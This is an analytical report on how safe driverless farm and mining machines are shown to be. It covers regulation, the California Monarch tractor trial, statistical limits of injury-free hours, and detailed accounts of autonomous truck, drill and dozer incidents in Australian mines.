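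Aby and Issa found only a few papers on risk assessment. The usual methods rely on past data, such as how often a part fails or a kind of accident happens, and those data hardly exist for autonomous farm machines. They also found few papers on human factors, which farming needs more than most industries do. Factories can usually keep people away from their robots, but some harvesting robots are meant to work in the same row as the pickers.

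Technical standards fill only part of the gap. The 2018 edition of ISO 18497, the main standard for these machines, covered work in the field but not repairs, road travel, farmyards, barns or people climbing on and off. Aby and Issa concluded that full compliance with that edition could not guarantee safety. A new edition came out in 2024, but KAN reports that Germany's workplace-safety representatives still consider the international documents unsatisfactory.

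Where no specific safety standard exists, engineers building a driverless farm machine have to do much of the safety analysis themselves. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes an autonomous orchard vehicle heavy enough to crush a person. Its developers judged the safety systems on existing autonomous industrial vehicles insufficient for an environment as variable as an orchard. They had no specific standard to follow yet, so they worked from a general one for machinery and published their risk assessment for others to use.

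### What a count of hours leaves out

Companies often answer doubts about safety by citing hours of operation without an injury. Shutske regards that as only a start. Regulators also need to know what situations the machine met during those hours, how its safety functions performed each time, and how many close calls there were. In a 2025 paper, Shutske and ten colleagues proposed pooling such records anonymously across companies, grouped by type of work and sensor. One pool might cover lidar on tractors that are tilling.

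Two driverless tractors could each run for 1,000 hours without hurting anyone, one alone in a wheat field and the other in a vineyard at harvest, stopping several times an hour for people who stepped out from between the vines. They would have the same number of injury-free hours, but only the vineyard tractor's record would be evidence that it can stop for people.

Officials at the committee's first meeting, in March 2025, doubted that they could use so much data. A scientist from the state's pesticide regulator said agencies lacked the capacity to sift through it and that it might be out of date by the time they finished, according to Agri-Pulse. An engineer from the workplace-safety agency asked how anyone could review tractors that combine lidar and cameras from several makers, since parts that pass their tests separately still have to work together. The same objection applies to pooling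 data by sensor type, because a lidar unit with a good record on one tractor may not perform as well on another that processes its signals differently.

The pool would also need a common definition of a near miss. Even BHP and Rio Tinto, which have full-time safety staff, seem to count near misses differently.

A third difficulty is that a machine can log only what it detects. If its sensors miss a worker kneeling behind a vine and the tractor happens to pass a metre away, the log shows nothing unusual. Somebody has to compare the log with an independent record, such as one from a second camera or an observer, for at least a sample of the hours. Shutske told the committee about research of this general kind, in which Carnegie Mellon University tested how accurately autonomous tractors in a Florida orange grove followed their path, detected obstacles and monitored themselves.

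### California's five-year trial

Two Californian vineyards show most clearly how hard it is to build a farm safety record. A state rule from the 1970s requires an operator at the controls of any self-propelled farm machine while it moves. In August 2021 the workplace-safety agency, Cal/OSHA, granted an exception, called a temporary experimental variance, that let two employers run driverless electric tractors made by a start-up, Monarch, for up to five years. The variance covered the Wente and Crocker & Starr vineyards and limited the tractors to 3 mph in autonomous mode, according to The Robot Report.

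The other conditions required a tractor to give a visible and audible alert when it detected a worker between 16 and 33 feet away, slow down when the worker was between 7 and 16 feet away, and stop if anyone came within 7 feet (about two metres) (Kernazitskas, 2022, *Petition File No. 596 Board Staff Evaluation*).

In December 2021 Monarch asked the state to change the rule itself. It proposed that each technology first run for up to 500 hours or a year with a driver aboard, then for another 500 hours, spread over all four seasons, with a remote operator on site. A technology would pass each stage only if there had been no close calls, incidents, injuries or accidents.

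Cal/OSHA concluded in April 2022 that the dataset was too small to show that an autonomous tractor was as safe as a human operator. The state's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board agreed, rejected the petition and told its staff to follow the trial. The board had refused a similar petition in 2019, when Cal/OSHA also found very little data.

Monarch's trial was too short to show that its machine was as safe as ordinary farm work, which supports the regulator's position. The company reported more than 1,300 operating hours over two years without accidents, injuries or close calls, according to Precision Farming Dealer (2022). The variance was then less than a year old, so some of those hours must predate it. By the rule of three, 1,300 hours without an injury give a 95% upper bound of about 2,300 injuries per million hours. US agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting recorded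 4.6 injuries per 100 full-time workers in 2020, or about 23 per million hours worked. The trial therefore could not rule out an injury rate a hundred times that of ordinary farm work. Showing with the same confidence that the machine's rate was no higher than the ordinary rate would take about 130,000 hours without an injury.

The comparison is rough, since an hour of tractor time isn't the same as an hour of a person's work, but no reasonable adjustment would close a gap that large. Completing a 500-hour stage without an injury is also weak evidence of safety, because even a tractor ten times as dangerous as average farm work would have about an 89% chance of doing so.

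Monarch's claim of no close calls could be stronger evidence, because close calls should be much more common than injuries, but that depends on what the company counted as a close call. When a worker steps within 7 feet and the tractor stops, one person might record a close call and another a success. Under Monarch's proposal, a single close call would have delayed approval, so companies would have had a strong reason to record such stops as successes.

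The trial could still have produced useful evidence of the kind Shutske wants. Monarch gave officials data showing that its tractors detected workers thousands of times a month. Suppose the tractors encountered workers 2,000 times a month for a year, and someone checked every encounter and found that the tractor had slowed or stopped correctly. The rule of three would then put the failure rate below 1 in 8,000 encounters. The true bound would be looser, because repeated encounters with the same worker in the same row aren't independent, but a year of checked encounters would be far more informative than a year's count of operating hours.

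No such analysis appears to have come out. When the variance reached its five-year limit in August 2026, no final results had been published, and the board had not put autonomous farm equipment on any agenda that year. The trial had run for about four years when the state committee found almost no injury data.

By then Monarch had stopped making tractors. According to Precision Farming Dealer (2026), Monarch laid off 97 workers in November 2025, and Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that Caterpillar, which makes driverless mine trucks, had bought Monarch's technology. Caterpillar left the farm tractor business in 2002 and will probably use the software in construction machines, according to Equipment World's *Caterpillar Absorbs Tech Stack from Struggling Autonomy Startup Monarch Tractor*. Any data from the trial therefore concern a product that farmers may never be able to buy again.

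According to Cal-OSHA Reporter's *California's Ag Workforce of the Future*, Cal/OSHA said after Monarch shut down that the two vineyards' variances remained in place for the time being and that it was evaluating two more, involving other companies. Outside such trials, the agency allows driverless tractors only where no workers are in the danger zone. Farms that follow this rule will quickly accumulate operating hours, but with almost no worker exposure to the machines.

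### A site with open edges

Even good encounter data from one vineyard might not apply to the farm next door, because farms differ widely in who is on them. A mine can train everyone it lets in, but a farm may take on a new crew for six weeks at harvest. A farm is often also a family's home, where children live and their friends visit.

KAN assumes that the public can generally walk into the danger zone around a driverless farm machine, so the machine must detect children and people with impairments as well as trained workers. KAN considers current assistance systems not good enough for this. It wants tests to use dummies that represent adults and children standing, kneeling and lying down, in everyday clothing. A sensor trained to recognise upright adults in high-visibility vests could work very well in a mine but miss a child lying in long grass.

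The danger zone also changes shape with the attachment, because a planter or mower behind the tractor can be much wider than the tractor. KAN therefore wants the tractor's safety system to recognise what is attached and to stop the tractor from moving off if the combination is unsafe. Another vehicle may also drive into the danger zone.

KAN gives technical measures priority over organisational ones. Organisational measures, such as escorts and entry rules, work in mines because the operator can enforce them. Monarch proposed signs at every entrance, readable from 50 feet, which would help with employees but not with children too young to read or people who don't come in through an entrance.

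Animals can't follow rules. The review *Food's future* points out that they may panic at a robot's noise or vibration and hurt themselves or a nearby worker. Such an injury could happen without the robot touching anyone, and an obstacle sensor would not detect it.

### Robots that work beside pickers

Keeping people and machines apart is even harder on soft-fruit farms, because some of the robots there help people working in the same rows. The University of Lincoln and Saga Robotics studied this between 2020 and 2022 in the MeSAPro project. Agriculture employs about 1% of British workers and accounts for 20% of workplace deaths, according to the University of York's *Medium-Sized AGV for soft-fruit Production (MeSAPro)*. The team wrote four scenarios for robots in soft-fruit harvesting, looked for where somebody could get hurt in each, and designed a response to each hazard.

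According to the Lincoln Centre for Autonomous Systems, the team then began building those responses into the software of Saga's commercial robot, Thorvald, including a system that adjusts the robot's navigation to people nearby. The engineering is careful, but a hazard analysis doesn't measure how often the problems it lists occur. In *Robot-assisted fruit harvesting*, Guevara, Wariyapperuma and colleagues (2024) followed the hazard analysis with a usability study of robots that carry fruit for pickers. They treat communication between robots and pickers as one of the new problems of sharing a workspace.

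Thorvald also shines ultraviolet light on strawberry plants to kill mildew, and the light can damage people's eyes. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (Adam, Ye and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include a Saga employee, models the robot moving from one row to the next as a person approaches from the side. It divides the surroundings into a green zone more than 7 metres from the robot, a yellow zone from 3 to 7 metres and a red zone within 3 metres, and counts anyone who reaches the red zone during the move as injured.

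The model represents the person, the robot and the sensors separately and simulates them step by step. An ordinary sensor has a 40% chance of detecting the person in the green zone and a 70% chance in the yellow zone, while an expensive sensor has a 99% chance in both. A curious person who doesn't know the risk always keeps walking. A trained person continues to the next zone with probabilities of 50%, 50% and 30%.

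A simplified calculation from these inputs assumes one chance of detection in each zone. Someone who walks straight in would then have an 18% chance (0.6 × 0.3) of getting past the ordinary sensor and a 1 in 10,000 chance (0.01 × 0.01) of getting past the expensive one. With training alone, the chance that a person walks straight in falls to 7.5% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3). On these numbers, the expensive sensor is a far better investment than training.

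However, Adam and colleagues chose the probabilities for their scenarios rather than measuring them in a field. The figure of 1 in 10,000 is also correct only if the two chances of detection are independent. Leaves that hide a crouching picker from the sensor at 8 metres may well still do so at 4 metres, in which case the second chance adds much less protection than it seems to. Records of real encounters could show how often that happens.

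Thorvald robots at one Californian vineyard largely avoid the risk of injuring workers. Six of them treat 200 acres of vines near Hopland, with a person in the field to control them, according to The Mendocino Voice. Each weighs about 900 pounds, roughly a tenth as much as a tractor and spray rig, so a collision would probably do less harm. They work after dark, when no pickers are in the rows.

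## How much of the safety comes from the site and how much from the machine?

Much of the safety of driverless mines comes from how people arrange the work, as it does with vineyard robots that run after the pickers have gone home. Most of the mines' safety probably comes from having nobody in the cab and from the mine operator's control over the site. The trucks' own sensing and driving also help, probably most when a staffed vehicle gets in the way, but nobody has measured how much.

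For collisions, the risk splits into three parts:

injuries per hour = conflicts per hour × collisions per conflict × injuries per collision

A conflict here means two vehicles, or a vehicle and a person, are on course to be in the same place at the same time. Reserving roads and keeping people out reduce conflicts. Sensors, brakes, good roads and knowing where everyone is make a conflict less likely to end in a collision. With no one in the cab, a collision can hurt fewer people.

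Because the three parts multiply, no cause accounts for a fixed share of the reduction in injuries. If a mine halves all three parts, injuries fall by 87.5%, and undoing any one improvement would double the remaining injuries. So it makes more sense to ask how much worse the safety record would be without each cause.

### The empty cab

Taking the driver out of the cab protects them however badly the truck drives. This explains nearly all of the fall in driver injuries at Jimblebar, since most of those injuries had nothing to do with collisions. Haight and Burgess-Limerick heard of an extreme case at an underground mine, where falling rock buried and destroyed a drill that was running by itself. An operator in the cab would probably have died, and the drill did not have to detect or avoid the rockfall to prevent that.

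Remote control gives the same protection without autonomy. Mines that want to get bulldozer drivers off dangerous stockpiles are more likely to use remote control than automation in the short term, according to Haight and Burgess-Limerick. The injury record is therefore weak evidence of how well the software drives. In Western Australia, driverless trucks have twice lost control after rain and hit other driverless trucks. Nobody was at risk either time, so neither crash added to the injury count.

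### Reserved roads and equipped vehicles

The reservation system is probably the main reason that trucks stay clear of one another and that failures to give way at Jimblebar dropped to zero. Each truck only has to stay on its own stretch of road, which isn't really a matter of driving skill. The system works because one operator directs the whole fleet. It may not require driverless trucks, since some mixed fleets treat staffed trucks as if they were autonomous.

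Graders, water carts and light vehicles have no reserved road, and they were involved in most of the reported collisions. Among the 53 driverless truck incidents in the Western Australian regulator's public database, the most common kind was a staffed vehicle entering a truck's permission line and making the truck brake. Haight and Burgess-Limerick counted 18 of these, seven of which ended in a collision. They describe only three collisions between driverless trucks that involved no staffed vehicle.

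Trucks drive the same loop all day, so they presumably pass each other far more often than they meet a grader. If so, the difference per encounter is even larger than the difference in those counts, but the database doesn't record encounters.

When staffed vehicles broadcast their positions, the system can react before a driverless truck's own sensors could detect them. In one accident, a worker restarted a stopped truck by hand and drove it up a ramp before it had resumed broadcasting its position, and a passing driverless truck could not stop in time.

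The screens in staffed vehicles protect less well because the driver has to read them correctly at the right moment. In some of the reported incidents, the driver had misread the screen or was looking at it instead of the road.

### Closed tunnels and open pits

Haight and Burgess-Limerick found no reports of injuries from automated underground loaders. They think this is at least partly because the loaders run in closed zones. But in open pits, people work among the driverless trucks all day, and staffed vehicles keep getting in the trucks' way.

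This is good evidence that segregation works, but it doesn't show how much difference it makes. The study gives no operating hours for the loaders, so their injury rate can't be compared with the trucks'. Loaders are also smaller than haul trucks and work in a simpler environment. Castellanos-Ardila, Punnekkat and colleagues (2022), in *A Context-Specific Operational Design Domain for Underground Mining (ODD-UM)*, point out that rock walls leave a machine few possible routes and make those routes easier to detect. They argue that mines offer a layer of control that public roads lack. But the walls can also leave little space for a refuge for people on foot.

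Closing a zone with a barrier at its entrance protects people only if no one is still inside. The white paper *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* describes incidents in which automated machines started up in an isolated area with several working faces (the places where miners dig) while people were still at another face. It cites a case study from Hecla's Greens Creek mine.

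Strict segregation therefore changes which mistakes matter. In an open pit, the driver of a water cart has to judge junctions correctly dozens of times a shift. Underground, someone has to confirm that the zone is empty before the machines start. There are far fewer chances to make a mistake, but a single one can put several people among machines that are running as if nobody were there.

Closing tunnels disrupts other work, so mines have a reason to look for ways to let staffed and autonomous machines share them. In *Safe Integration of Autonomous Machines in Underground Mining Environments*, Castellanos-Ardila, Hansson and Punekkat worked through the example of a single-lane, two-way tunnel 5 km long and 6 metres wide. Their design divides the tunnel into zones and uses laser gates and parking sensors to detect which are occupied. A staffed machine must never be in a zone where an autonomous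 one is operating.

A safety controller continuously sends the machines a signal that means it is safe to run. It cuts the signal if a staffed machine enters the wrong zone, if somebody presses a stop button, or if a machine's own signal disappears. Every autonomous machine in the area then stops, and the drivers of staffed machines receive an order to stop. A broken controller also stops everything, because the machines treat losing the signal as a stop command. People then restart the machines by hand.

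This is still segregation, but in smaller zones that open and close as traffic moves. It is a proposed design, and it assumes that everyone in the tunnel is a driver inside a vehicle, so it would not protect a miner on foot at another face.

Surface mines that mix autonomous and human-driven vehicles have less agreed guidance. In *Safety Requirements for Mixed-Traffic Operation of Autonomous Haulage Systems in Surface Mining*, Ede, Pekarski and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University in Germany call for clear standards for integrating autonomous machines into mines and propose a structured safety concept for mixed traffic.

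DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, takes a related approach to automated vehicles on company premises in general. It wants companies to divide their sites into areas according to traffic conditions. The hazards and requirements depend heavily on whether an area contains only automated vehicles with known speeds and routes or a wide mix of traffic. If that is right, any safety figure for a driverless vehicle needs to come with a description of the traffic around it.

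### The people who keep the site simple

People have to work to keep a mine within the trucks' operational design domain. The best account of that work is *From truck driver to systems engineer* (Pascoe, 2023), a study of how jobs changed at a Western Australian mine. It draws on interviews with 25 of the roughly 450 people who worked with driverless trucks there, including control-room staff, excavator operators, technicians, supervisors and designers. The interviews, held between January 2018 and February 2019, also covered what work the system left to people and what they did when the procedures didn't fit the situation.

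Eighteen of the 25 said their role had changed. Twenty-four said their skills had "changed or diminished", though the question didn't separate the two.

Much of the remaining work is keeping the map of the mine accurate. Dumps change shape as trucks tip rock on them, so staff survey the new ground and rebuild that part of the map. They also drive out to check that the junctions, corners and ramps on the map match the real ones.

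Other people deal with things the trucks cannot judge for themselves:

- Technicians clear objects that have stopped a truck. The object may be spilled rock, an animal, a lane divider that nobody surveyed or a vehicle that has lost its radio link, and the truck cannot tell which.
- Excavator operators choose each loading spot and plan three or four trucks ahead. Bulldozer drivers keep the ground there smooth, because a truck may treat a rough floor as an obstacle and stop short.
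- Field staff report potholes as well as rain. Without a lower speed limit, a worker said, the trucks go flat out "until something breaks".
- Light-vehicle drivers lock working areas against the trucks. At Jimblebar, trucks drove into areas that somebody had forgotten to lock.

The staffed machines also have to work around the trucks. A grader driver who once took over a whole road now grades it in short sections.

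The workload is uneven, with long quiet spells and then a network failure that stops trucks all over the mine. A human driver would go round a broken-down truck, but driverless trucks queue behind it, so a small problem grows until somebody clears it. Interviewees said people stay in the most demanding jobs for two or three years on average.

Pascoe did not count how often any of these tasks prevented an accident, and interviews at one mine cannot show that. But the interviews make it doubtful that the trucks alone account for the safety record. The same trucks at a mine with too few surveyors and technicians would probably have a worse record.

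### Good roads and room to stop

Automation can improve a mine's roads because driverless trucks work poorly on bad ones. The people Pascoe interviewed said automation had forced the mine to keep its roads, junctions and earth banks closer to standard. A driverless truck stops at spilled rock until somebody clears it, whereas a human driver steers round it and may never mention it. A mine with human drivers would presumably get some of the same safety benefit if it maintained its roads as carefully.

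But a water-cart operator told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that the roads had become rougher since the driverless trucks arrived. The operator suggested varying the trucks' paths slightly so that they don't wear "tram tracks" into the surface.

The site also has space for trucks to leave their lanes without hitting another machine. Jimblebar's driverless trucks left their lanes 190 times but had only 33 recorded contacts with other machines, many of them with excavators during loading. Even if every contact had begun with a lane breach, about 83% of breaches would have ended without contact. Many of those were probably small drifts, and some of the others avoided contact by luck. But a truck that slides out of its lane on a haul road often meets only an earth bank or an empty stretch of road.

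Stopping is usually safe for similar reasons. The system holds other trucks back, nobody is aboard to be stranded, and the main consequence is lost production. The exception is a slippery road, where hard braking can start a slide or make one worse. Ten of the 53 incidents in the Western Australian database involved lost traction on wet roads, and some of those roads were wet because a water cart had just sprayed them. So the trucks' main safety response, stopping, depends on people managing the road surface.

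### A simulated mine with and without drivers

Real mines change many things at once when they automate, but a simulation can hold the site constant and change only the trucks. Goli, Moniri-Morad and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *A Simulation-Based Risk Assessment Model for Comparative Analysis of Collisions*. They modelled an open-pit mine in Nevada with three fleets: one fully staffed, one 20% autonomous and one fully autonomous.

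They searched US accident reports from 2009 to 2021 for collisions between trucks and calculated an average yearly rate per mine, A. For newly hired drivers on the morning shift, which they treated as the worst case, the accident probabilities they fed into the simulation were:

- fully staffed: 0.69 × 0.52 × A ≈ 0.36A
- 20% autonomous: 0.69 × 0.52 × (0.8A + 0.2 × 0.15A) ≈ 0.30A
- fully autonomous: 0.01A

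The 0.69 is the share of truck-related injuries that happened to workers in their first five years, and the 0.52 is the share that happened on the morning shift. The 0.15 is based on a US Bureau of Mines estimate that human error causes 85% of truck accidents. Goli and colleagues assumed that an autonomous truck in the mixed fleet would avoid all the accidents caused by human error, leaving the other 15%. For the fully autonomous fleet, they assumed a 99% reduction.

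The simulated chance of a collision in a year averaged 20.9% for the staffed fleet, 18.8% for the mixed fleet and 1.7% for the autonomous fleet. Goli and colleagues say the 92% drop between the staffed and autonomous fleets confirms that full automation is effective. But a large drop was inevitable, because they had input an accident probability for the autonomous fleet that was 97% lower than for the staffed fleet.

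They reran the model with different random seeds and slightly different inputs, and the results barely changed. That shows the calculation is stable, but it doesn't test the 99% assumption. If they had used the 85% figure for both kinds of fleet, the probability entered for the fully autonomous one would have been 15 times as high. Even 85% is hard to justify, because removing human error doesn't stop a machine from making errors, such as driving too fast on a wet ramp.

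The model also leaves out graders, water carts and light vehicles, so it excludes the encounters that cause most of the reported collisions with real driverless trucks. It is more useful for studying the mine's layout. The junction where trucks enter the mine was the most dangerous with all three fleets, and the one leading to the digging area came second, but a mine could redesign both junctions without automating anything.

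### The case for the machine

There is good evidence that the machines also contribute to safety. No collision occurred in 11 of the 18 incidents in which a staffed vehicle entered a driverless truck's path. Sometimes the other driver braked too, but in one case a light vehicle drove through a junction without stopping and passed less than 10 metres from a turning truck. The truck had braked for it, which a tired or distracted truck driver might not have done.

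Driverless trucks are also more predictable, which makes it easier for everyone else to stay out of their way. Excavator operators told Pascoe that they now see the truck's lane on a screen and know exactly where it will go, whereas human drivers used to back in by different routes.

The trucks also don't get tired or lose concentration during work that interviewees called monotonous. It is hard to tell how many accidents this prevents. In the injury data that Goli and colleagues used, only 20% of truck-related injuries happened between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. But the paper doesn't give the hours worked on each shift, so the risk per hour could still have been higher at night.

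The software can also compare planned paths and predict some conflicts before the vehicles are in sight of each other. A human driver can't do that without similar equipment. Haight and Burgess-Limerick judge that driverless trucks have about a tenth of the overall collision risk of staffed trucks. The ratio is the same as in Rio Tinto's near-miss figures, so their estimate may not be independent evidence.

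These arguments support the haulage system as a whole more strongly than the individual truck. Predicting conflicts depends on a complete map and on other vehicles broadcasting their positions. A truck would lose both if it left the mine. It would keep its own sensors and brakes, but the evidence for the sensors is weaker. Haight and Burgess-Limerick heard that obstacle detection works poorly in reverse and that trucks have hit things behind them.

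People may also take more risks around a truck that reliably brakes. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suspect that the driver who crossed the junction was counting on the truck to stop. They point out that somebody could have died if the road had been wet.

### Data that would separate the causes

Mixed fleets offer the best opportunity to separate the site's contribution from the machine's. When a mine converts its trucks a few at a time, staffed and driverless trucks share the same roads, weather, graders and water carts. If the system coordinates both kinds of truck in the same way, most of the site's contribution is the same for both. Researchers could then compare contacts with other vehicles per encounter. Counting injuries instead would favor the driverless trucks because they have no driver to injure. The mine would have to rotate the trucks among routes, because otherwise it might give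 the driverless ones the easy routes.

Staffed mines could run the opposite test by improving their roads and fitting anti-collision equipment while keeping their drivers. Any fall in collisions would show how much safer a mine can become without automating its trucks.

The haulage system's logs could help the mine record what first resolved each conflict, whether a refused reservation, a warning based on a broadcast position, the truck's own sensors or a person swerving. Engineers could then replay the event without that protection to see whether the next protection would have resolved it. The mine would also need to record how many hours people and staffed vehicles spend near the trucks, since a pit where they are rarely close together will have few conflicts regardless of how well the trucks drive.

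If driverless trucks in a mixed fleet hit staffed vehicles half as often per encounter as human drivers do, a substantial part of the safety gain would be due to the trucks. Some of that advantage could carry over to another site, provided it came from the trucks' own sensors and braking. If the two rates were about equal, most of the fall in collisions would be due to the mine.

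## How do accidents happen on controlled sites?

Accidents on controlled sites mostly happen when the control system and the people on site have different information. For example, a water-cart driver doesn't know that a truck is about to turn, or the system has no record of a worker standing beside a truck. Broken parts cause fewer accidents.

The best public record is the Western Australian regulator's database. Haight and Burgess-Limerick counted 61 incidents involving automated equipment in it from January 2010 to May 2021, 53 with haul trucks and eight with drill rigs. In 18 of the truck incidents, a staffed vehicle entered a truck's permission line, and seven of these were collisions. Another ten were slides on wet roads, and ten more, less than a fifth of the 53, were mechanical or electrical failures.

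The database doesn't record how many hours the trucks operated, so these counts are better evidence of what kinds of accident happen than of how often. Most entries are only a few sentences long, but regulators have published enough detail about a handful of accidents to follow what went wrong step by step.

### Where the map and the ground disagree

One night in August 2014, a control-room operator at Jimblebar directed a driverless truck to turn right at a junction and drive round a loop that would bring it under an excavator's bucket. The junction and the loop were both on the control system's map, but nobody had marked the junction on the ground or told drivers that trucks would be using it, according to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*.

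A water cart was coming the other way. Its driver had a screen for following the truck's path but wasn't fully aware of where the truck was going. The driver tried to get out of the way after realising the truck was about to turn across the road. The truck detected the water cart but, at about 40 km/h, could not stop in time. The collision badly damaged the truck and left the water-cart driver with minor injuries.

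The truck's permission line didn't help, because it keeps out other driverless trucks but not water carts. WorkSafe WA found that the mine had inadequate procedures for planning and assigning roads in the software. Somebody could release a new junction before anyone had marked it out in the pit. Requiring someone to confirm the markings before a road is released would probably have prevented the accident.

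Markings can't keep up with the changing lanes beside an excavator, though. At Jimblebar, the machines that clean up beside excavators had more incidents than any other kind. Dozer drivers who weren't watching their screens were surprised that the system had put a truck's lane through where they were working.

Some drivers did look at the screen but misjudged what it showed. In March 2016 another water-cart driver saw a truck on the screen, decided there was room to turn, and carried on. The truck could not detect the water cart well from that angle. It braked late, its wheels locked, and the two vehicles collided. In June 2019 a lighting tower was shining into a water cart's windscreen, so the driver relied on the map display, misread the truck's position, and stopped 3 metres short of it.

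Other drivers were looking at the screen when they needed to watch the road. In January 2015 the driver of a light vehicle was approaching a junction, couldn't see the truck's permission line on the screen, and zoomed out to find it. The truck was already turning towards the vehicle, and they stopped 5 to 10 metres apart. In another case the screen was between the front seats, so the driver had to look away from the road to use it. The truck made an emergency stop about 4 metres away. That junction's layout didn't comply with the mine's traffic plan, and the mine was already rebuilding the junction.

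In May 2018 the mismatch was reversed, with a boundary on the ground missing from the software. Staff at an open pit wanted to move an autonomous drill to another part of the site, so they updated the digital boundary it had to stay within, but they got the new boundary wrong. The drill drove across a line of cones marking the edge of an area where staffed drills were operating. Workers saw it behind a staffed drill and called the control room, which stopped it about 15 metres from the staffed drill.

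The drill presumably never crossed the digital boundary, so the boundary could not have stopped it. The workers had time to react because drills move slowly. A truck at 40 km/h would have covered those 15 metres in under 1.5 seconds.

Obstacle sensors are not a reliable backup against errors like this one. Five months later, an autonomous drill moving to a new location hit a parked light vehicle. The mine took the rest of its autonomous fleet out of service while it tested the hazard detection.

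### Stopped trucks that start again

A truck that has stopped can be more dangerous than a moving one, because people walk up to it. In December 2019 two driverless trucks in Western Australia drove forward just as workers were about to take them over. DMIRS's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from the state's mines department, gives the sequence:

1. A trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, and the two trucks stopped.
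2. Staff believed that the trucks had lost their connection. In fact, other vehicles nearby had lost theirs, and the system was holding the trucks still with a virtual "safety bubble" around those vehicles.
3. Two workers went out to drive the trucks away by hand. Because staff thought that no driverless truck could start again, they also gave instructions to switch off the vehicles in the area.
4. Switching off the last disconnected vehicle removed the bubble. The trucks returned to their last command, sounded their horns twice and moved forward.
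5. One worker climbed into the cab and took control. The other got out of the way as the second truck drove past.

The mistaken belief was reasonable, since driverless trucks do stop when they lose their connection. Neither worker noticed the lights showing that the trucks were in exception mode and could restart. DMIRS suggests that earlier communication problems may have made people less alert to the danger. The trucks could not compensate for the mistake, because they did not detect a person about to board.

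People can also misread a machine's mode from inside the cab. In June 2014 a "check driver", who was riding in a truck to calibrate it, accidentally switched it to manual. Nobody steered for the next 15 seconds, presumably because the driver thought the system was still steering, and the truck ran up a bank of earth.

Two other accidents followed a lost connection. At Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine in February 2019, a reversing truck stopped when its link to the control room failed. When the link returned, the truck's lidar detected a parked truck behind it. The truck stayed still at first, then reversed into the parked truck. Mining Magazine's *Autonomous truck collision at Fortescue's Christmas Creek* reports that the company insisted this was not a failure of the haulage system. Haight and Burgess-Limerick think there was clearly some error in communication between the truck and the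 control room, and point out that an occupied light vehicle could have been behind the truck.

The other accident happened at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland in August 2023. The connection failed while a driverless truck was in position to be loaded, so the excavator's operator lowered the bucket to the ground and left the cab. The operator was on the way back when the connection returned and the truck began reversing towards the excavator. There was no time to move the boom, and the truck damaged a hydraulic cylinder on the digging arm, according to the Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate's *Incident periodical* (2023). The operator was unhurt.

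*Implications of an autonomous truck incident*, in Australia's Mining Monthly, reports that Queensland's chief inspector of coal mines said no equipment was defective. The miners' union called the incident a failure of safety systems. They can both be right. A truck that resumes its task when the network comes back is working normally, but somebody decided to let it do so without checking who was nearby.

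In each of these accidents, the stop lasted only as long as its technical cause. Such a stop can prevent collisions between trucks during a network failure, but it doesn't make the trucks safe to approach. The Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate asked mines whether they sound an alarm before restarting and whether they first confirm by radio that everyone on the circuit is ready. It also asked whether excavators should be able to detect that their operator isn't in the seat.

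Waiting for radio confirmation delays production after every network failure, so mines have a reason to let trucks restart by themselves. An alarm causes almost no delay, but in the 2019 case the horn gave the workers only enough warning to jump clear.

Boarding driverless trucks remains a problem even at mines that have rules for it. In December 2025, a worker in Canada climbed onto one without the required protection to lubricate it, according to the Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2025).

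### Fourteen seconds at Wilpinjong

At the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales, semi-autonomous bulldozers pushed rock along parallel strips called slots, reversing to the back of the slot after each push. On May 27, 2019, a trainee was supervising three of the bulldozers from a control trailer, with an experienced operator as instructor. A person was working in a 120-tonne excavator behind the slots, at the foot of a rock face.

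The excavator's main protection was a ridge of earth between it and the slots. But the excavator's operator built the ridge while working along the face, so it existed only where the excavator had already been. The mine also had a rule that no staffed machine should enter a slot in use.

After a meal break, the operator told the trainee and the instructor the plan for the afternoon. They didn't discuss where each dozer was, and the operator believed all three had moved to the southern end, when one was still working further north, in slot 16. Piled-up material blocked the operator's view of it, according to the NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019).

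The excavator worked south past the end of the ridge and entered slot 16, facing away from the dozer there. The trainee had been watching a second dozer. When the third dozer stopped pushing, the trainee switched to it and began looking for the fault. At about 1:40 p.m. the dozer in slot 16 reversed into the excavator and shoved it 1.5 metres sideways into the rock face.

The dozer kept reversing, and hit the excavator several more times, because it had not yet reached its programmed position. Its tracks began to slip, and after they had slipped for five seconds, the control system registered a fault and stopped the dozer, 14 seconds after the first impact. The excavator's operator had tried to radio the control trailer, but other people were talking on the channel. By the time the operator got through on another channel, the dozer had stopped. The operator had no other way to stop it from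 the excavator, according to the NSW Resources Regulator's *Investigation Information Release*.

The operator was unhurt but needed help to get out, because the collision had damaged the excavator's ladder.

The mine had two digital boundaries around the area. The outer one set off an alarm if an equipped vehicle drove in, and the inner one stopped any dozer that tried to drive out. Neither helped here, because the excavator was supposed to be inside both and stayed there all shift. Once a person has a legitimate reason to be inside the boundary, the site needs another way to keep the machines away from them.

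The excavator didn't have the dozers' positioning system, and a damaged sensor had disabled the other system that could have shown where it was, so neither the dozers nor the trainee could locate it. The trainee's screen had four camera views of the selected dozer and two small views of each of the others, so a collision could be on the screen and still be easy to miss. A camera covering the whole area would have helped, but nobody had reset it, and its picture shared a screen with other software.

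The system let each dozer make 12 passes before its supervisor had to reconnect to it, so it was normal for a dozer to work with nobody watching. A supervisor dealing with one dozer's fault could not watch the other two. It would therefore be unfair to blame the accident on a trainee's inattention.

### When braking causes the slide

In one of the wet-road slides, in July 2017, an empty truck was going down a curved ramp at 47 km/h when its rear wheels lost grip. The truck braked moderately and slowed to 9 km/h while staying in its lane. It then strayed from its programmed path, which triggered emergency braking, and slid sideways into a bank of earth. The ramp seems to have had too much water on it. Engineers who analysed the truck's data concluded that it had operated as designed.

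In May 2018, another truck slid on a wet ramp, turned about 90 degrees, reached a dry patch and rolled onto its cab side. A driver in the cab could have been badly hurt. Nobody was nearby, as in the other slides that Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe.

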